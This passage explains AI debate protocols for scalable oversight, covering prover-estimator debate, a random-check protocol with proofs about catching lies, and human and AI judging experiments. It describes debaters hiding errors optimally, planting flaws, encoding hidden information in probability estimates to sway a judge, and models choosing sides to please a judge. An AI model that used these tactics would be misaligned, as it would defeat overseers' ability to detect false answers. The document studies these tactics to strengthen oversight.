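Either way, Bob loses 0.56 if he lies and 0.31 if he is honest. Because the weights grow, Alice gains more from the round in which she catches Bob than she lost earlier.

Now suppose Alice offers a true proof in nine steps, all necessary. Bob denies the conclusion and says that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. His probability for any step is off by only 1/9, so Alice gains 0.11, well below 0.31. With these weights, Bob benefits from doubting a true proof.

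The designers can fix this by lowering the earlier weight to 1/9 and the initial reward to 1/81. Bob then loses 0.012 by agreeing and 0.11 by denying, so he does better by being honest. But Alice's reward for telling the truth to an honest Bob falls from 0.31 to 0.012.

The stability condition generalizes this. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most e in the probabilities of its parts can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρe. ρ equals a known quantity called fractional block sensitivity. To keep Bob honest, the weights must shrink by a factor of ρ for each level of the argument. The table shows arguments with one level of subclaims.

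| True argument | Stability (ρ) | Bob's error on each true part he doubts if he denies the conclusion | Alice's reward if both are honest (1/ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine samples needed, nine positive | 1.8 | 56 points | 0.31 |
| Five of nine samples needed, six positive | 3 | 33 points | 0.11 |
| Five of nine samples needed, five positive | 5 | 20 points | 0.04 |
| Nine of nine proof steps needed, all true | 9 | 11 points | 0.012 |

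The gap widens with depth. With five levels of subclaims, the reward for honesty is about 0.03 at ρ = 1.8 and about two millionths at ρ = 9. The designers must therefore decide in advance how fragile an argument they will accept. An honest prover whose only argument is more fragile than that may lose to a doubter, even when both debaters know the answer.

This limit is serious because the arguments that led to the protocol were fragile. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, praised the technical work but did not think it solved the examples from 2020. The condition at the time required errors to shrink from each level to the one above, which excluded any argument whose errors accumulate. The revised condition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, but long chains of necessary steps still receive very little reward.

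Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that a stable argument exists whenever each basic claim has enough independent evidence behind it, because Alice can then go with the majority of the evidence. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If someone filled all nine bottles from the same dirty bucket, Alice would win with nine positive samples even if the well were clean. For mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, the researchers suggest having a computer check the proofs and keeping debate for less precise evidence.

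### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough, she can secure a minimum average reward by telling the truth, however much computing power Bob has. In the examples above, this minimum is the initial reward. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only somewhat more computing power who limits her average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she lies on 10% of questions, her reward falls by about 10%.

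Without stable arguments, the protocol may fail to reward a true answer, but Alice still has nothing to gain from a false one if Bob is well trained. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. This no longer holds if designers rely on voting to make arguments stable, because safety then depends on the evidence being independent.

Honesty is the result of a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. According to the revised proof, if Alice has a stable argument that she fully understands for all but a small share ε of questions, she answers fewer than 5ε of them wrongly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. But honesty isn't a dominant strategy, because the right estimates for Bob depend on how Alice plays. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice may still profit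 from lying on a particular one. Li and colleagues later designed a protocol without these two weaknesses.

The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It starts with a Bob who thinks every combination of answers equally likely, then repeatedly corrects any pattern Alice could exploit until none remains. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can carry out this procedure on questions that are too hard to check, and training has to find such a Bob in some other way. His task also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, because he may need a probability for every combination of true and false. Nine subclaims have 512 combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. The 1,000 intervals were manageable only because Bob could treat them all alike.

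Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. Suppose she knows which interval contains the factor and he doesn't. She can say that his 99.9% for that interval is too high and gain 0.999, far more than she would get for an honest answer. Her best strategy would be to plant an error, wait for Bob to underestimate the chance that it's there, and point it out herself. When a reader asked about a flaw that only Alice can find, Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that the protocol fails if Alice is much stronger. Giving Bob access to Alice's reasoning might help.

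Another reader asked about a judge who finds every claim with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the judge's answers inconsistent. Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic human bias is a big problem that can make the result unsafe even if the debate works perfectly.

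In principle, developers could tell whether training has worked from Alice's average reward, since she can't earn as much by lying as by being honest. This check works only if Bob is close to his best response, because Alice can earn a high reward with false answers if he is badly trained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

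Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small language models in *When Debate Fails*. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. In each debate, the prover broke the claim that a certain answer was correct into subclaims, the estimator gave probabilities for them, and the prover chose one subclaim to pursue. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

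Guan and Hou mostly used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for both roles, trained for up to 100 iterations with three debates per question. They updated the estimator at every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration, so it had at most 20 updates. They also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 iterations.

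Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero. In a sample debate with the trained 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator put every subclaim near 50% even though it could read the passage, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

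Guan and Hou conclude that the agents collapsed into uninformative strategies and that the incentives in the theory don't carry over to this kind of training. The evidence for a collapse is weak. The prover's behaviour barely changed from the original model's, which suggests that it never learned a strategy. An estimator that assigns 50% to everything is also easy to beat. Under the original scoring, a prover that could tell true subclaims from false ones would gain 0.5 in the last round of every debate. The experiment also rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors, but the prover didn't take advantage of this.

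The theorem assumes a prover who can answer every subclaim and an estimator who responds almost optimally, and the models in the experiment met neither condition. The results therefore don't contradict the theorem, as Guan and Hou acknowledge. They also kept the debates shallow and built no arguments with hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol defeats obfuscation. They call the failure structural and not just a matter of scale, but they also list model size and computing power among its likely causes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

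The result is more worrying as evidence about training. The estimator didn't become reliably calibrated even though it learned from verdicts on individual subclaims, which is more help than a human overseer could provide on questions too large to check. The prover's rewards were noisy and only weakly related to whether it was right, even in shallow debates. Learning from them would be harder in deep debates, where the theory predicts a smaller reward for honesty. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator on curated subclaims until its probabilities are dependable, and only then training the prover against it.

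## A protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published an alternative to prover–estimator debate in which Bob can follow the same procedure against every opponent. Its guarantee holds for each question separately. Bob checks whether Alice's argument is too fragile to trust, and if it isn't, he picks one part at random for closer examination. He doesn't have to find her mistake or estimate how likely it is.

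### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a simple rule for combining the parts of an argument, such as "the claim is true if most of the parts are true". They also agree on a number of levels, d, and a limit, ρ, on how fragile an argument may be.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Under the agreed rule, these answers must add up to the claim she is defending, or she loses.
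3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If it is more sensitive than ρ allows, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. Alice must defend her answer to it, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d levels, a human judge decides the subclaim that remains. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer to it, and Bob wins if not.

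Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that has written a social science paper. The paper relies on a statistical assumption, which people would accept if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Alice lists the published papers and says which ones are correct and support the assumption. If Bob draws one of them, she might split her verdict on it into claims about its data and methods, and the splitting continues until a person can check a single claim directly.

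A person must also be able to verify easily that each split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct answer to the claim. Otherwise Alice could list 99 favourable papers, leave out 200 unfavourable ones, and defend a false conclusion using only true subclaims. A debater loses if a person can't easily verify that their split is valid, even if it is.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

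Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking a wrong one. If Alice claims the same two-thirds share of a much larger literature, this minimum approaches 25%.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single wrong answer would reverse the majority, so a random check may have only a 2% chance of finding the error. Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it.

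Fractional block sensitivity, the measure of stability in prover–estimator debate, captures this difference. Call a set of subclaims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them at once would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

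minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every subclaim and Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every critical set

where q is the number of subclaims. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve.

When Alice says 66 of 99 papers, any 17 of the 66 form a critical set. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. He gives the other 33 a weight of zero, because an error there could only strengthen her conclusion. When she says 50 of 99, each of the 50 papers is a critical set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

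Bob draws each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. Suppose a conclusion holds if the data are genuine and at least two of three analyses support it, and Alice says the data are genuine and all three analyses support it. The claim about the data is critical by itself, so its weight is 1. Any two analyses are critical together, so each analysis gets a weight of ½. The total is 2.5, so Bob checks the data 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. He therefore has a 40% chance of catching Alice whether the data are fake or two of the analyses are wrong. If he drew the four subclaims with equal probability, he would catch fake data only 25% of the time.

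Alice can do a similar calculation to hide her errors. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as a pair of linear programs with the same solution value. Alice gives each critical set a weight, making the total as large as possible while the sets containing any one subclaim have weights that sum to at most 1. In the example, she gives the data a weight of 1 and each of the three pairs of analyses a weight of ½, which again totals 2.5. If she picks a critical set to lie about with probability proportional to its weight, each of the four subclaims is false 40% of the time, so Bob has a 40% chance of finding a lie however he chooses which one to check.

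Alice's weights also let Bob prove that an argument is too fragile. If the limit is 4 and Alice says 50 of 99, Bob can list the 50 critical papers and give each a weight of 1. Anyone can then confirm that the sensitivity is at least 50. If an argument is within the limit, no such list exists, so Bob can't win by falsely calling it fragile.

### Why a false answer can fail at every level

The protocol has a guarantee for an honest Alice and another for an honest Bob. Alice always wins by being honest if she meets three conditions:

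- She can find a suitable split at every stage.
- She can correctly answer every subclaim in it.
- With those correct answers, the sensitivity of every split is at most ρ.

Her answers then add up, Bob has no valid objection, and the judge agrees with her at the end whichever subclaims Bob draws, so she is certain to win however Bob plays.

The other guarantee is that if Alice's original answer is wrong, an honest Bob wins with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever she does. The proof follows a false claim down through the levels.

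Suppose Alice is defending a false claim. A valid split with correct answers to all the subclaims would lead to the truth, so at least one of her answers must be wrong. Correcting all the wrong answers would reverse her conclusion, so together they form a critical set and their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, or Alice would already have lost. Bob therefore draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, Alice must defend another false claim one level down, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the judge sees a false claim with probability at least (1/ρ)^d, unless Alice has already lost.

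With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/64, or about 1.6%. A lie that is hidden as well as possible would therefore survive 63 of 64 debates. Developers can deal with this by running the debate many times and rejecting Alice's answer if she loses once. After N runs, the chance of catching a false answer is at least

1 − (63/64)^N

which reaches 99% at N = 293. Alice can't escape by changing her argument between runs, because the bound holds for every argument she could use.

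Each run requires one human judgement about a small claim, so 293 runs need at most 293 judgements. With 99 subclaims per claim, the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. The next table shows how the number of runs depends on the limit with three levels.

| Sensitivity limit (ρ) | Minimum chance of catching a false answer in one run | Runs needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 35 |
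| 4 | 1.6% | 293 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 50 | 0.0008% | about 576,000 |

At ρ = 50, random checking has become pointless. If Alice says "50 of 99" at every level, her conclusion depends on 50³ = 125,000 claims at the bottom, and it would be quicker to check them all.

### A weak incentive in a single debate

Even a small chance of losing makes a false answer worse than an honest one that always wins, but the difference can be very small. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, Alice earns 1 point per debate by being honest and an average of 63/64 − 1/64, or about 0.97, by telling the best-hidden lie.

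A similar problem arises in the theory of rational proofs, in which a verifier pays provers according to their answers. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) defines the utility gap as the amount a prover loses by answering wrongly. If the gap is small, a prover may "get lazy" and return a default answer without doing the computation. In the debate above, Alice would prefer to lie if lying saved her effort worth more than about 0.03 points.

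*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) explains that larger payments can widen the gap between what honesty and lying earn. If Alice loses 63 points instead of 1 when she loses a debate, the best-hidden lie earns her nothing on average, while honesty still earns 1 point. This difference is still hard to learn from, because training would reward that lie in 63 of every 64 debates and punish it heavily in the other one.

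Rewarding Alice only if she wins all 293 debates gives a clearer signal, because a lie then has at most a 1% chance of succeeding. But it also makes the result very vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice wins all 293 debates only about 5% of the time.

Developers could instead compare how often Alice loses. Suppose the judge gets 1% of claims wrong in either direction. Over 1,000 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 10 on average, and a dishonest Alice at least 25. This works only if Alice can't predict the judge's mistakes. The theorem defines the correct answer at the bottom of the tree as whatever the judge says, so this issue doesn't arise there.

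*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives another reason to worry about occasional mistakes. It models debaters who never see the correct answers and must learn from the judge's verdicts. For some problems, debaters who work together can keep their total errors to m if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, total errors grow in proportion to k times m. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each attempt, k wrong answers eventually cause only slightly more than k errors. The debate model is more abstract than Li and colleagues' protocol, so the comparison doesn't give an error rate for that protocol, but it does suggest that developers shouldn't assume a 1% error rate in judging leads to a 1% error rate in what the debaters learn.

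### When honesty is dominant for Alice

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is true for Alice if she meets the three conditions, because honesty then wins every time and no strategy can do better.

The protocol can fail if the only arguments for the true answer are fragile, or if Alice can't find a sturdier one. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the limit is 4, and the debate has one level. If Alice honestly says 50, she loses immediately. If she exaggerates and says 66, her argument passes the sensitivity test. Only 16 of her 66 answers are false, so Bob finds a false one just 24% of the time, and Alice wins the other 76% of single debates by exaggerating the evidence for a true conclusion.

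Repeating the debate removes most of the gain from exaggerating. If Alice exaggerates, she has less than a 1% chance of avoiding a loss after 17 runs. But the honest report still loses, so the protocol cannot reward her for telling the truth on this question. As in prover–estimator debate, fragile arguments make the protocol less useful but don't make false answers safe to give.

Li and colleagues consider the limit natural for questions that depend on imprecise human judgements, since people should distrust a conclusion that one misjudged paper could overturn. This argument is convincing for a literature review, but less so for a long proof, which may be sound even though every step is necessary.

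Even when honesty is dominant, Alice may have several honest ways to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines this freedom in the earlier protocol in which a debater states a probability for every step. The judge allows small errors in those probabilities, so the debater can adjust them to convey information about an unrelated question. Each step conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. A debater could therefore influence the judge without risking a loss. The proposed remedy is to look for persistent bias across several steps, because checking one step at a time would miss it.

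Li and colleagues' protocol has no such probabilities, but Alice can still choose among different sturdy arguments for the same conclusion. For example, if she wanted to promote a particular study, she could choose an argument that features it. The guarantee covers whether her answer is correct, but it doesn't limit what else she tries to achieve.

### What Bob gains from honesty

Bob's strategy of drawing papers at random is not strictly dominant in a single debate, because it isn't the best response to every strategy Alice might use. If Alice lies about 17 papers and Bob happens to know that a particular paper is one of them, he would do better to pick it than to draw at random and have a 26% chance of finding a lie. Random drawing gives him the best guaranteed result when he knows nothing about where the errors are.

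Repeating the debate makes the claim of dominance nearly true. If Bob has a 99% chance of catching a false answer over 293 debates by drawing at random, no other strategy can improve his chances by more than one percentage point.

If Alice is right and has a sturdy argument, Bob loses whatever he does. Following the rules is then a dominant strategy for him, but so is every other strategy, including doing his job carelessly. He gains nothing by admitting that she is right.

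*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows how such indifference could interfere with training. In its example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and a proposer can support either answer with one of two arguments. The judge gives the correct answer if the proposer uses the strong argument, whatever the critic says, but gives whichever answer the critic names if the proposer uses the weak one. The proposer begins with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after a loss.

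If the critic always gives the opposite of the proposer's answer, the proposer soon settles on the true answer, giving a wrong one at most 1.5 times on average. But if the critic always repeats the proposer's answer, a proposer who starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument never loses and never changes. The proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, so the expected number of wrong answers over 1,000 rounds is at least 250.

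Both critics have the same worst-case score, because a proposer who knows the truth and uses the strong argument would beat either of them every time. A developer choosing critics by worst-case score would therefore have no reason to prefer the useful one. The theory of learnability proposes counting only the losses the critic could have avoided. The total number of wrong answers is then at most the proposer's losses plus the critic's avoidable losses.

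This problem is less severe in ordinary training, which rewards average performance. A critic who merely agrees scores worse whenever the proposer makes a mistake that the critic could have exposed. But as proposers become more honest, such mistakes become rare, and critics gain less from looking for them.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, developers may not need to train Bob. He needs only the structure of the argument, not knowledge of whether any subclaim is false. If the combining rule is simple enough, an ordinary computer program could calculate the weights and draw a subclaim.

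The protocol also needs no concessions. Even if Bob can't find a flaw, he can draw a subclaim without saying whether he believes it. Alice can't stall by pretending not to understand him either, because he asks her nothing that she has to interpret. She must either argue for the subclaim he drew or lose.

### How few checks could be enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can catch lies with far fewer checks if the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for answers. This holds even if Bob is honest, he and the judge can share everything they know, and both can see Alice's entire tree of claims. In the tree, every claim at the bottom is a different question, and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ.

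Suppose that Bob and the judge together ask m of the questions at the bottom, and want to reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε whether or not Alice's answer is true. They need

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and a permitted error rate of 1%, m must be at least 63. The protocol uses 293 runs, less than five times this minimum, and the ratio stays about the same as debates get deeper.

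The proof starts with a tree in which everything Alice says is true. Bob and the judge would ask each question about this tree with some probability. Sensitivity multiplies from level to level, so the sensitivity of the whole tree is at least ρ^d. However Bob and the judge distribute their m questions, they therefore look at some critical set of bottom claims with probability at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the correct answers to just those claims makes Alice's conclusion false, but Bob and the judge can notice only if they ask about one of them. With ten questions and a sensitivity of 64, they have at most a 16% chance of doing so.

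The lower bound counts the questions that Bob needs to ask as well as those that the judge asks, so it includes the work of finding the faulty step. It is compatible with the finding of Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge can settle a computation of a million steps by reading about 23 bits, because in their model Bob has unlimited computing power and can point to the faulty step.

The bound also treats human judgement as a black box that answers each question without revealing how it reached the answer. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate makes this assumption. Classical results show that, without it, a single powerful prover can convince a weak verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, but the verifier needs access to the details of the computation. For human judgement, someone would have to "read the code" that produces people's answers, which Li and colleagues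 consider implausible.

A smaller departure from the assumption might still help. An AI system that has learned to predict people's answers could guess where Alice's errors are without asking a person about every claim. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

*How to Avoid Debate* shows what a single AI can prove when the problem has more structure. It cites a proof that no single-AI method works efficiently for every computation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every one of a thousand unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check them all. But if the result stays the same even when 50 of the answers are wrong, a false result requires more than 50 wrong answers, and 59 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong one.

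Random checks work only if the AI can't change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will inspect. In one of the protocols in *How to Avoid Debate*, the AI commits to its answers in advance by sending a checksum, a short summary calculated from all of them. If the black box is a low-degree polynomial, a single query is enough against an AI with limited computing power, but human judgement is unlikely to have that structure.

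The thousand-answer example has a fractional block sensitivity of at most 20, because a weight of 1/50 on each answer covers every critical set. Li and colleagues' protocol can also handle arguments whose parts differ in importance. It lets Alice construct the argument as the debate proceeds, whereas the protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* require a complete description of the computation at the start.

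## Experiments with judges: assigned sides and freely chosen sides

Li and colleagues define the correct answer to the last subclaim as whatever the judge says. In an experiment, the judge is a particular person or language model and can be wrong. Researchers use questions whose answers they know, so they can count how often the honest side wins.

Several groups have run such experiments with people, or with AI models not trained to win debates. Most experiments assign each debater a side, so a debater who realises that the other side is right has to keep arguing against it. In some newer experiments the debaters choose their sides, and in one a critic may agree with the answer it is checking.

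### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people hold one- or two-turn debates on questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Guan and Hou later used. Neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

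Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran longer debates with experienced debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their nineteen participants, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Each question was about a science fiction story, roughly 28,000 characters long, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Continuing slightly lowered the judge's score.

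Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. They did so in 74% of 96 consultancies, where a single expert defended an answer that was right half the time. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions had no clear answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and kept repeating quotations.

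Each debater received a graded score, the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. This rule penalises admissions severely. If an admission lowers an answer's probability from 10% to 1%, the debater's score falls from −3.32 to −6.64. The rule also discourages gambles. A risky argument that is equally likely to move the judge from 10% to 1% or to 19% leaves the average probability unchanged, but lowers the average score to −4.52. Irving and colleagues had hoped that graded scores would stop losing debaters from gambling. This one should, but it gives them even less reason to concede.

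Michael and colleagues did not penalize debaters for long debates. They reasoned that a penalty would give a debater who expects to lose an incentive to lose faster, perhaps by making a worse argument.

### What hidden text contributes

Hiding the story from the judge helps debate because a genuine quotation can settle a dispute that the judge could not settle by reasoning alone. Each side also has a reason to quote what the other leaves out. If the judge can read the story, much of this benefit disappears.

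Judges learned more from the human debaters than from the human consultants, even though the debaters revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%), so the benefit of debate doesn't come only from how much text the judge sees. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support everything with quotations. Here, treating silence as a concession seems to help the judge.

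In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same dataset, with both people and models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether this extends to questions without hidden text. They used nine tasks of 128 questions each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and either the same model or a weaker one as the judge. In three tasks, the debaters had read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which tested abilities such as mathematics, logic and interpreting images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

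Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks but did less well against a more demanding baseline, a judge who answers alone. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate beat a judge who answered without the article but not one who had read it. On the other tasks, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers train models to answer questions and not to judge debates. That is plausible, but debate's clearest successes are still on tasks where the judge mainly lacks a document. A supervisor of a more capable AI system may have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

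### Consultants who have to defend falsehoods

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a person who can't check a model's claims decides its reward. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that everyday chatbot use has the same structure, since one model answers and a person decides whether to accept it. Unlike a chatbot in normal use, however, a consultant is told to defend a wrong answer half the time.

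That instruction can make consultancy look worse than it is. Suppose a judge believes any consultant 90% of the time. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge is right

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

of the time, no better than a coin toss. If the consultant picks its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge is right 74% of the time. A debate format with 76% accuracy would beat the assigned consultant by 26 points and the free one by only 2.

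Something similar happened in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

The comparison between debate and consultancy also depends on how well consultants lie. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. An AI system that lies more skilfully would make consultancy less accurate, and debate would look better by comparison even if the debates had not improved.

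Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose its answer. It convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, so a developer who used these verdicts as rewards would reinforce the model's mistakes. In the corresponding version of debate, one debater defended the answer it would have given on its own, and the other had to argue against that answer. Compared with the consultant, the first debater convinced the judge slightly less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong. This is better evidence for debate than the comparison with a consultant forced to lie, although the opponent must still attack correct answers as well as wrong ones.

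### An instruction never to concede

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, rules out agreement more strictly. Its debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, whose instructions included "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." Each debater also had to argue from a broader belief that matched its statement. The researchers added this requirement because models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on one position and express it in different words.

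The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment and balanced each group so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic version, each person judged one debate, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn.

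Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The two changes differ by about 19 points, but this probably overstates debate's advantage because the debate group started 10 points lower. After the arguments, the debate group was about 9 points more accurate.

After the debate, 42% of judges still chose the false statement. A dishonest debater with that chance of winning would have had no reason to concede under win-or-lose scoring, even if the rules had allowed it.

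Rahman and colleagues (2025) also found, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, that debate helps people who start with opinions. For claims about COVID-19 and climate change, human judges did 4 to 10% better with debate than with consultancy. On COVID-19, debate raised accuracy by up to 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics who had started out wrong. The smaller gain among sceptics is a little disappointing, because people with mistaken beliefs most need a persuasive correction.

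AI judges benefited less in the October 2026 study. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate, which also gave each of them a skilled argument for the wrong answer.

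The researchers also tried groups of judges. For human judges, the best method was to collect independent votes and weight them by confidence. With this method, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges in panels of three or seven could concede to one another. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone held the correct answer conceded 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer conceded only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed with seven judges drawn from different models, where judges in a correct minority conceded 11.1% of the time and judges in a wrong minority conceded 27.8% of the time. A willingness to concede is therefore not enough to make a group more accurate.

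### Debaters who choose the side the judge prefers

Letting debaters choose their sides could avoid forcing some of them to lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested which sides models choose. They asked four models several times for their views on moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently across different wordings.

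Each model then received a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own view and chose which side to defend. A model that put duty above vengeance, for example, might be told that the judge was vindictive. The models frequently switched to the side that would suit the judge, but they rarely abandoned their own view when no judge was described. So a free choice of sides is not necessarily an honest one, and a developer who sees two models pick the same side can't assume that both believe it.

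Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, with no assigned outlook. All four debating models won more often when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

A simpler explanation for why sincere debaters won, even though their arguments looked worse, is that the judge tended to share their views. In the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 84% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. If the judge had learned much the same moral views as the debaters, a debater defending its own belief would usually also be defending the judge's. Since the questions have no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the judge became more accurate.

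Speaking order also affected who won. The second debater won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings when it could read the first debater's argument before replying.

### A critic who may agree

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026), Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako of Palaestra Research began with debates in which two models each proposed a solution to a programming problem. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after consultancies. It apparently inferred that one debater must be correct because both seemed confident and answered each other's objections.

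With Naman Goyal, they then changed the second debater's role. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses the following rules.

1. The proposer solves a problem.
2. The critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree with it.
3. Both debaters write two rounds of speeches, without seeing what the other is writing in the same round. Neither may change sides.
4. The judge decides whether the solution is correct.

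The debaters can both win or both lose, so a critic can concede that the proposer is right without losing the debate, but only at the start. In the baseline, a consultant defends its own solution, so neither debate nor consultancy forces anyone to defend a falsehood.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The researchers scored its verdicts by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones, then averages the two. This prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, doing so gives 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

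Debate helped three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The table also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
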